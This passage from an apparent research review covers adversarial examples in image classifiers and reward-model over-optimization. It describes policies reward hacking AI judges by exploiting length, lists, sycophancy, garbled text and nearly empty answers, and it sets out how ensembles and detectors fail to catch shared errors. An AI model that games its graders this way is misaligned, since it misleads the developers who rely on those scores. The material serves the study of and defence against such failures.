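If the search exploits quirks of one model, an unrelated model should not recognize the resulting images. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemma 3 4B, a language model that also accepts images.

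They took the model's activations at a chosen layer for a word such as "Jupiter" and subtracted the average for 100 other words, which gave a direction for the concept at that layer. They then used Direct Ascent Synthesis to make an image whose activations at that layer pointed in the same direction. They did this for over 100 concepts at seven layers and asked GPT-5 what each image showed.

When given a hint about the category, such as "animal", GPT-5 recognized more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, half of the activities and 30% of the celebrities in images made at the model's first layer. The result for seasons is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among four would be right 25% of the time. Without hints, GPT-5 reliably recognized only animals, and it recognized almost none of the celebrities or nationalities at any layer.

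Many of the images that GPT-5 recognized would not be easy for people to recognize. Two separately trained models therefore responded to some of the same patterns, including ones that people cannot readily see, as the features account predicts. Other images contained written words, so part of the transfer came from GPT-5 reading them. Wybitul and colleagues did not count how many images contained words.

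Recognition fell to nearly zero at layers 15 and 20. Wybitul and colleagues had compared the directions for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In early and late layers, each direction matched photographs of its own fruit better than photographs of the other. In the middle layers, both directions matched white noise better than any photograph. A search in those layers follows a score that ranks noise above real fruit, so even a perfect search would not produce an image of an apple. InternVL 3 8B, another model of the same type, showed no such drop on animals.

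### How much of image space a class fills

A model's perceptual manifold for a class is the set of all images it confidently assigns to that class. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of these manifolds in two ways, using up to a million images per class. They generated the images with their unbudgeted search from random noise, stopping when the model reached 90% confidence. That threshold is high for adversarially trained networks, which are typically 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly.

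The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over different directions. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th main direction, the ratio is

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Samples that vary equally in ten directions have a ratio of 10. If they vary in only two directions, with variances of 9 and 1, the ratio is about 1.2.

The two-nearest-neighbours method estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than m times as far away as the first with probability m⁻ᵈ. For example, it is more than 10% further away about 15% of the time in 20 dimensions, but almost never in 500. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with d, so the figures for perceptual manifolds are lower limits.

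| Model | Numbers per image | Participation ratio: model | Participation ratio: real images | Nearest neighbours: model | Nearest neighbours: real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

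For an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the participation ratio was above 130,000, compared with about 20 for real images. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

For CLIP, the search required a score of at least 0.6. Real images usually score about 0.3 with simple captions such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. All the samples shown look like noise.

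They repeated the full-size experiment with a string of random letters instead of a caption. The search succeeded again, and the dimensions were statistically indistinguishable from those for real captions such as "a photo of a bedroom".

The figure of 3,060 is a participation ratio computed from the sampled images, not the dimension of the region they lie in. In the strict sense, every such region has all 3,072 dimensions, because a small enough change to an image inside it leaves the confidence above 90%. The samples started as noise, and for N images of pure noise with D numbers each, the participation ratio is about D / (1 + D/N), which gives 3,063 for a million CIFAR-sized images. The measured value is almost the same, so it mostly shows that the search hardly had to change the noise. This means that nearly any random image is very close to one that the network classifies as a cat with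 high confidence.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, had already measured the dimension of these regions without starting from noise. They started from a training image of another class and searched for the target class only within a random flat slice of d dimensions through that image. In general, two flat surfaces meet only if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the whole space, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. The whole space here has 3,072 dimensions, so if d is just large enough for the slice to reach the class, the class's region has about 3,072 − d dimensions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this came to more than 3,000 for all ten classes, so the regions are enormous by this measure too.

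### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that large regions make adversarial examples inevitable, because a region that fills most of the space must pass close to every image. They worked this out for a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space.

1. Take a random image and the random centre of the ellipsoid. Each of their coordinates is uniform between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, so the difference between them has a variance of 1/6 in every direction.
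2. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the directions. Each of these adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance, for a total of (D − d)/6.
3. Within the ellipsoid's own d directions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre. If the ellipsoid has an effective radius R smaller than this, a gap of about √(d/6) − R remains, and its square is added to the total.

With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the perpendicular part is 3,052/6, or about 509. With d = 3,060, it is 12/6 = 2. In simulations, the total squared distance was about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for those that spanned the whole space. Most of the 50 came from step 3, because these ellipsoids were too small to reach the image. The expected squared distance between two random images is 512, so a low-dimensional region is hardly any closer to an image than another random image is.

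The calculation explains the trend better than it explains the size of real attacks. An attack with an L∞ limit of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most about 3, which is far less than 50. The perceptual manifolds of ordinary networks must therefore come much closer to images than these ellipsoids do, and the manifolds' dimension alone does not explain why.

### The trend across 18 networks

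If large regions cause fragility, more robust networks should have smaller ones. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. As accuracy under attack rose, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the nearest-neighbour estimate fell to about 150. The squared distance from random noise to the region rose from almost zero to about 600. Distances from real images were slightly smaller but followed the same trend, as did results from ImageNet networks.

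The samples also became recognizable, but only for the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, the horse, dog and deer samples were recognizable, and these classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In a network with 43% accuracy under attack, the ratios were between 1,397 and 3,016, and the samples still looked like noise.

Santurkar and colleagues had got good pictures from a much less accurate robust classifier, but their searches started from blurry images that already had the colours and rough layout of the class. The starting image seems to matter as well as the network.

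Although the samples varied along fewer dimensions, their main directions of variation matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance, even for the most robust networks.

The trend does not establish that dimension causes fragility, because nobody trained a network to have a lower-dimensional region while leaving everything else the same. It is also harder to interpret because Fort and colleagues, working with random slices, found that higher dimension went with better accuracy, more training data, wider networks, and more resistance to random noise and common image damage. Networks trained on random labels had lower-dimensional regions.

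Fort and Surya Ganguli worked on both papers, and both results may be right, because the papers measure dimension differently and study different kinds of robustness. But low dimension alone cannot be enough to make a network robust, because then training on random labels would make networks more robust.

Averaging networks was the exception in the earlier work. It improved accuracy but lowered the dimension, because the dimensions missing from each network's region roughly added up. If each region lacked 60 of the 3,072 dimensions, the region for an average of ten networks would lack about 600 and still have nearly 2,500. This rule fitted well only for small ensembles, but it may explain why averaging three networks had not stopped Nguyen and colleagues' search. Averaging shrinks the region available to the search but leaves it far larger than the one real images occupy.

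### Objections to both accounts

Salvatore and colleagues present their geometric explanation as an alternative to both older accounts. They argue against the off-manifold account by pointing out that Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the data manifold. The geometric explanation allows for adversarial examples on and off the manifold, because a region that fills almost all of image space passes close to both realistic and unrealistic images.

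They make two objections to the features account. The first is that accepting that networks rely on non-robust features means giving up on making machine vision resemble human vision. That may be a reason to dislike these features, but it is not evidence that networks don't use them. The second is that robust networks do more than ignore certain features, because their whole perceptual manifold shrinks to far fewer dimensions, which the existence of non-robust features would not explain.

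This second objection is weaker than it looks, because the participation ratio depends on what the search adds to the noise. Suppose a robust network responds to only 200 broad patterns. Each search keeps the starting noise and adds a different mixture of these patterns, and the mixtures have an average squared length of 600. The noise still varies in all 3,072 directions, but the participation ratio falls to about 380 because most of the variance is in 200 of them. The features account predicts this kind of change, because only large changes to the robust patterns can raise the score.

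The random letters are better evidence for the off-manifold account. CLIP could not have learned from photographs which textures go with a meaningless string, so when a noise image matches the string twice as well as real photographs match their captions, the match does not come from a pattern that predicts that caption. A photograph of those letters on a sign would be a fair match, but the search did not produce anything like one. A supporter of the features account could reply that the string still has an embedding, and that the search may reach it by combining patterns useful for other captions. That would be closer to superposition than to the original claim, because the combination of meaningful patterns would itself be meaningless.

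The pictures from Direct Ascent Synthesis suggest the opposite. If CLIP's output were arbitrary everywhere outside its training data, a search starting from a blank image would have nothing to guide it towards a volcano. Optimizing the same score can produce either noise or a volcano, depending on the search method, so CLIP must contain both useful features and responses that were never tested on real images.

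How the outputs look is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a learned scoring model. If an image generator tuned to raise its CLIP score produces sensible pictures, the generator's tendencies may be keeping the search away from noise, much as the layers do. A longer or less constrained search against the same scoring model could still end in noise.

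## 2022 to 2026: whether reward models and AI graders share their errors

Averaging several judges, or checking one against another, helps only with errors that the judges do not share. Experiments since 2022 have found both shared and unshared errors in reward models and AI graders.

### Search against a judge

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single score. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. If r(a) is the score of answer a, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that people prefer a to b as

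1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

and training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. An AI grader is a general language model that receives an answer together with instructions for marking it, and sometimes a rubric, which is a list of criteria.

The simplest search is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead trains the language model, called the policy, on the judge's scores for its answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable.

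Researchers use the KL divergence from the original policy to measure how far a search has moved the policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its original one. For best-of-n selection, the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose judge j gives an answer the score q + c + uⱼ, where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and uⱼ is an error private to judge j. Searching for answers that judge 1 scores highly raises q, c and u₁. Judge 2's score then rises with q and c, but not with u₁.

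As in the two-number example, the off-manifold account in its simple form predicts that most errors will be specific to one model, while the features account predicts that models will share errors. But the superposition experiments showed that separate networks can also share accidental errors, so a shared error supports the features account only if the cue that causes it predicts quality in ordinary data.

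If the two kinds of error are independent, the average of J judges has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u) / J

The table shows the spread (standard deviation) of the error for judges with a total variance of 2.

| Type of error | One judge | Average of ten judges | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half shared, half private | 1.41 | 1.05 | 26% |
| All private | 1.41 | 0.45 | 68% |

With half of the variance shared, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the spread by only 29%.

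*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) connects this formula to best-of-n selection. If the averaged error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected answer's score exceeds its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. This limit is 4.3 for one judge in the table and 100 candidates. With ten judges, it reaches 4.3 at about 4,300 candidates if their errors are half shared and at 10²⁰ if their errors are all private.

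Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, the scores are the same as if the answer were one point better and the judges had scored it correctly. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors they don't share, so detecting shared errors requires an outside check, such as human judgement or a problem with a known solution.

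### The over-optimization curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the quality of answers changes as a search continues. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's choices, and searched for answers that the proxies scored highly.

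As the search continued, the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score mostly kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score would peak at 1.0 with about 150 answers and fall to 0.75 with about 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β in both formulas. The size of the policy hardly changed where the gold score peaked.

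Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average, and the gold score would never drop. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. In their example, a proxy learns that longer answers are better, which holds in the training data but fails for extremely long answers. The example fits both accounts, because length predicts quality in the training data and the search pushes length beyond the range where it does.

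The method Gao and colleagues used can detect only errors that the gold model does not share. If the proxy and gold models both overrated long answers, the gold score would keep rising as the answers got longer. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not carry over to human judgement.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train a chatbot on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, although a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

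Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They treat the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that has seen M comparisons knows something about at most 2M answers, of which a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt. The best it can do is to pick the best of those. Its gain in quality, for a KL divergence of at most K, is therefore no more than

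σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The data limit rises very slowly with more data under this rule. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, choosing among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √log M fitted the peak gold score almost exactly (R² = 0.992), but log M fitted nearly as well (0.990). For the larger proxies, √log M was more clearly the better fit.

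In this theory, if the proxy gives each answer its correct expected quality, quality levels off but does not fall. A falling gold score therefore means that the proxy systematically overrates the answers the search finds. The curves alone do not show whether the overrating comes from predictive cues or from accidents.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with groups of five proxies. The five shared the same starting pretrained model and training data but used different random seeds. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

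With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, all three methods improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree, the improvement was up to about 75%. With these wrong labels, the gold score still peaked and then fell under plain averaging, but not under the two cautious methods. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimization, but preventing it also required a small divergence penalty. These gains show that the five proxies made partly different errors, although they differed only in their seeds.

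In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and also varied the pretraining. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each copy with five seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On ordinary test data, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 25 models was at most 1.2 percentage points.

Reward models diverged when one of them was used to select outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues had one of the largest reward models choose the best of 64 summaries, then scored its choices with the others. The improvement measured with reward models from the same pretraining run was 89% of that measured with the first model, and with models from other runs it was 76%. The missing 24% looks like error that models from other runs don't share. The remaining 76% is a mixture of real improvement and shared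 error, which these scores can't separate.

The next table shows how often the selected answer beat the original policy's answer, according to a larger reward model. The ensembles averaged five scores.

| Task | Single reward model | Five from one pretraining run | Five from separate pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful answers, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

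The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the models it evaluated. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a general language model as the evaluator instead, they saw more over-optimization, which suggests that the shared training data had hidden some of the errors.

Averaging their weakest reward models also failed to prevent reinforcement learning from over-optimizing against them. With the lightest divergence penalty, summaries optimized against a single small reward model scored −1.78, compared with −1.31 for an ensemble from one pretraining run and −0.82 for an ensemble from separate runs. All three scores improved to about −0.4 when a stronger penalty limited the optimization.

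Separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, so some researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three output layers and reached gold scores similar to those of three full reward models. This may mean that much of the error that reward models don't share arises in the last layer. The result provides little evidence about errors in the shared body of the network, which the three output layers cannot cancel.

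*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the policy that is best for the members' average score. This is the policy developers want if the members are right on average, but otherwise it includes whatever bias the members share.

Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles on school mathematics problems, where correctness is easy to check. They used every combination of five reward models to choose among a weak language model's 32 attempts at each problem. Using all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge and reduced how much the scores overstated quality. The plain average selected a correct answer for only 10% of problems, although 37% of problems had a correct attempt. Five more elaborate methods, including taking the lowest score, did not do clearly better than the plain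 average.

### Panels of AI graders

AI graders from different companies would seem more likely to make independent errors than copies of one model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025. Each model judged whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another. For each of 1,000 pairs, the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

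The average correlation between two graders' errors was 0.39. For J judges with an average correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would give an equally reliable average is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

which is 2.2 for Kohli's nine graders. At this correlation, it could never exceed about 2.6, however many graders someone added. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single grader 71.8%. Independent graders with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

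Shared difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of this gap, depending on how finely Kohli grouped the pairs by human disagreement. In about half of the cases where all nine graders were wrong, they had called the sentences contradictory, although only 16.5% of the pairs were. The graders evidently tend to make the same errors on ordinary text, with no search involved.

Newer models may share even more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same architecture.

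Exploits also carry over between graders. According to *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), responses optimized for one AI judge also received the highest scores from three others.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a more serious case. They used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to match its scores. Some scored answers immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The two kinds agreed with the gold judge about equally well on ordinary answers. Liu and colleagues then trained chatbots against each kind of judge.

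Training against judges that scored immediately made the gold score rise and then fall, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Training against reasoning judges raised the gold score to a very high level, where it stayed, because the chatbot had learned to write fluent answers that the gold judge scored highly even though they failed to do what the user asked. This chatbot, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, also won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, which had played no part in its training.

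The reasoning judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and they worked much less well without it. They probably copied some of the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning, which would explain why the gold judge failed but not why GPT-4.1 failed too. GPT-4.1's failure suggests that it shares a weakness with the gold judge, though the result does not show whether that weakness comes from a cue that normally predicts good answers.

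These results show a weakness in a common way of detecting exploits. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for instance, measures exploits by the growing gap between the training grader's scores and those of a stronger grader from another model family. A growing gap is good evidence of errors private to the training grader, but this measure would have missed much of what Liu and colleagues found.

Graders can also share an error because they share instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy against one grader and checked it with three stronger graders from different families. Using a stronger grader in training reduced the errors that came from misapplying the rubric. But graders given the rubric still preferred the trained policy, while graders without it preferred the original policy. The trained policy's answers were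 more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and the rubric did not adequately cover those last three qualities. Neither account of adversarial examples is needed to explain this result, because a grader could follow such a rubric perfectly and still reward worse answers.

### Length, lists and flattery

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five exploits that their ensembles did not prevent. In one task, people had slightly preferred longer summaries and summaries that copied more from the source. Reinforcement learning against an ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the length of the longest passage copied from the source. In another task, the reward models checked whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources. The policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

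The features account explains these cases well. Length and copying predict human preference in the training data, so using them helps every reward model predict those preferences, and a policy can increase both without improving the summary. They are non-robust in a sense similar to the features in images if the allowed changes include any rewriting that leaves quality the same, although people can easily see them. On the off-manifold account, the reward models were also extrapolating, because the optimized summaries were much longer than the preferred ones in the training data.

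The fifth exploit fits less well. In the helpfulness task, about half of the policy's answers became lists when it trained against any one of three of the five reward models, or against the average of all five. In the human data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so the format did not predict preference overall. It might have predicted preference for certain questions, or the reward models might have inherited the association from pretraining. An exploit can also survive averaging without working on every reward model, as this one did.

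Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models can make the same errors when they extrapolate far from their training data. Such errors would be both off-manifold and shared, which contradicts the simple prediction that off-manifold errors are specific to each model.

AI graders have similar weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and wordiness among the cues that policies exploit when a grader marks them against a rubric. Some of these cues appear to be connected, because training a defence against one can also reduce another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a defence trained only against sycophancy also cut the average length of answers from 347 to 178 tokens, and one trained only against excess length cut sycophancy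 from 72.4% to 42.1%.

Correcting for one cue may not be enough. In the 2024 study of direct alignment methods, correcting for length did not reduce over-optimization and might have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length, as one would expect if a model with less capacity relies on simpler cues.

### Garbled and empty answers

Other inputs score highly despite containing nothing that normally indicates a good answer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) searched for them by training a policy to raise one reward model's score while lowering another's. The search succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

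These are clear examples of private, off-manifold errors, but the search rewarded answers that fooled only one model, so it could hardly have found any other kind. Nakkiran's ensemble-based attack on image classifiers had the same limitation. The results show that private errors exist in strong reward models, but they don't show that these errors cause most failures.

A comparison in the same paper suggests that ordinary training seldom finds them. In a test with a gold model, the special search produced answers that the proxy overrated for all 128 test prompts. A policy trained in the usual way, but for three times as long as was best for quality, produced such answers for about 8% of the prompts.

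Even so, correcting the errors the search had found helped with ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the reward model's training data, labelled as worse than normal ones, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Reinforcement learning could then run for three times as many steps before quality fell, and it produced better chatbots.

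They also measured whether disagreement between two reward models indicates poor quality. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 for answers from the special search, but only −0.05 for ordinary answers. Penalizing disagreement therefore works best on the strange inputs that the off-manifold account describes.

Some contentless exploits work on more than one grader. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reported that a program giving the same irrelevant response to every question achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an AI judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested nearly empty answers to reasoning problems on graders from several developers. The graders also received the correct solutions, yet some marked up to 80% of the nearly empty answers as correct.

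Some of the nearly empty answers resembled the beginning of a real solution, which may be weak evidence that a correct solution follows. Others contained no words, and it is hard to see how they could predict correctness. These wordless answers support the off-manifold account of where the errors lie, but not the idea that the errors differ between judges.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* describes graders that were trained to resist nearly empty answers and still performed well on standard tests. In the two-number example, removing the weakness lowered ordinary accuracy only in World A. By that test, the nearly empty answers exploit a weakness more like World B's accidental ones, even though many graders share it.

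### Image reward models

Developers also tune image generators to get higher scores from learned judges. Some of these judges, such as HPSv2, predict which pictures people will prefer, and others measure how well a picture matches its prompt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in this setting as scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse.

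*Reward-Instruct* (2025) found artefacts and repeated background objects in pictures from leading reward-tuned generators. *PAST* (2026) lists distorted structures, lost detail and uniform patterns, and calls the problem unresolved. *DiT-Air* (2025) tuned a generator by following HPSv2's gradient back through part of the process that produces each picture. HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor pictures, so the team stopped training early to limit this.

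The repeated objects resemble Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, in which extra copies of a pattern often raised a classifier's confidence. A judge that detects an object but is insensitive to the number of copies could reward both kinds of image. This would fit the features account, since the object is a sensible thing to detect. Distortions are harder to assign to either account without knowing whether they go with higher ratings in real preference data.

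*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges of aesthetic quality, human preference and agreement with the prompt. Tuning an image generator to score well with any of them produced images with unrealistic artefacts and high scores. This suggests that the judges share a blind spot, but it does not show that images made to exploit one judge would also score highly with another. Each judge could have its own weakness, and the generator could tend to break down in similar ways whichever one it exploits. Adding a judge that detects artefacts made the images more realistic, so not every judge has the blind spot.

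### Where the comparison with image classifiers is weak

Text consists of separate words, so an attacker cannot change all of it very slightly, as they can the pixels of an image. Bukharin and colleagues tried two older attacks on a reward model, both of which make small edits to a text. One replaced words with synonyms and fooled the model on 19% of test prompts, but never under a stricter test that required the gold score to be unusually low. The other changed the style and never succeeded. Small perturbations nearly always fool an ordinary image classifier.

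There is also no agreed limit on how much an attacker may change an answer. A small change to an image leaves its correct label the same, but an added paragraph may improve an answer, so someone has to judge whether the higher score is an error.

Which errors a search finds in a judge depends mostly on the search method. Best-of-n selection can return only answers that the language model writes. If garbled text that a judge wrongly scores highly appears once in a trillion answers, a search through 60,000 will almost certainly miss it, but long, flattering or list-filled answers are common enough to appear among the first few. Best-of-n results therefore underestimate how many off-manifold errors a judge has.

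Reinforcement learning can move further, because each update makes the next step more likely. But it updates one set of weights using scores from many prompts, so it favours behaviours that raise the score on almost every prompt over changes that suit only one. That would favour broad cues such as length, whichever kind of error is more common in the judge. An attacker who edits text directly can tailor changes to a single input, which may be why deliberate searches find high-scoring nonsense more easily than ordinary training does.

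## 2017 to 2026: whether staying close to the data protects a judge

A developer can protect a judge that fails only on unusual inputs by keeping the search among realistic ones. This protects the judge only partly if it also relies on cues that can mislead on realistic inputs. Earlier results were mixed. Stutz and colleagues found errors among images that a generative model could produce, while Fort and Whitaker got recognizable pictures out of CLIP by making broad patterns grow faster than fine ones.

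Developers have tried rejecting unusual inputs, moving them back towards the data before judging them, and penalizing a search for producing them. Each remedy needs a measure of how realistic an input is, which usually comes from another trained model that also makes errors. When a remedy fails, the search may have found a realistic input that the judge gets wrong, or an unrealistic one that the measure wrongly rated as realistic. Only an error on a realistic input is evidence against the off-manifold explanation.

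### Detecting unusual inputs

A detector gives each input a suspicion score, so it is a learned judge too, and a program can search against it. An attacker who knows the detector can lower

L(x, t) + c · D(x)

where L is the classifier's loss for the target class t, D is the detector's suspicion score, and c sets how much the detector counts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) surveyed ten detectors and concluded that the properties they looked for were not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them.

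Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector would be almost as great an achievement as a robust classifier. In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may refuse to answer. It is robust around an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the right label or refuses. Anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2:

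1. Show the attacked image to the detector. If the detector gives a label, use it.
2. If the detector refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of the attacked image for one that it accepts, and use the label it gives that input.

The search always succeeds, because the original image x is within ε/2 of the starting point and the detector accepts x. Any point the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must label it correctly.

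The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. The point halfway between the original and the attacked image is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the classifier mislabels the attacked image, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the image.

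Neither construction is practical, because nobody can search every input near an image. Tramèr used the theorem to check whether the claims for 14 published detectors were plausible, and found that the claims for 12 of them implied far more robust classifiers than any known at the time. One detector supposedly reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L2 perturbations of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had not been tested against attacks designed for the specific detector.

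The theorem does not disprove such claims, since a very slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. But Tramèr argued that a shortage of data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computing power does. Results for defences with mathematically proven accuracy fit the theorem well. On CIFAR-10, a leading classifier of this kind scored 39% at 4/255, and a leading detector scored 37% at 8/255.

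The theorem holds whatever causes the errors, so the difficulty of detection is not evidence for either account. But it makes the off-manifold account less useful in practice, because even if every attacked image lies off the manifold, recognizing those images reliably is about as hard as classifying them correctly. The theorem covers only searches that stay within a set distance of a real input, so noise images from an unrestricted search may be easier to detect.

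### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

The second step of Tramèr's construction replaces a suspicious image with a nearby acceptable one. Purification attempts something similar with a generative model. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure first adds noise to the attacked image xₐ:

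x = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · z

Here z is random noise and α sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. In the main CIFAR-10 test α was about 0.9, so the typical noise in a pixel was about five times the largest change the attacker could make to it.

The noise should drown out the perturbation but leave the object visible, so that the diffusion model can fill in realistic detail. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise to both clean and attacked images never moves their distributions further apart, but too much noise also removes the object.

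DiffPure classified 70.64% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attacks of up to 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra training data. This looked like strong support for the off-manifold account, because DiffPure had left the classifier unchanged.

The result depended on how well the attack worked, and DiffPure is hard to attack. Computing the gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, and the noise differs on each run. Nie and colleagues had approximated the gradient. Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) instead computed it through a shortened denoising process and averaged it over 20 random runs.

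*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected mistakes in earlier gradient code and purified each attacked image ten times instead of once. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) used the same random noise in the attack and the test. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The tests used different networks and versions of the method, so small differences mean little.

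| Evaluation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues: approximate gradient, one purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim: better gradient, one purification | 46.84% |
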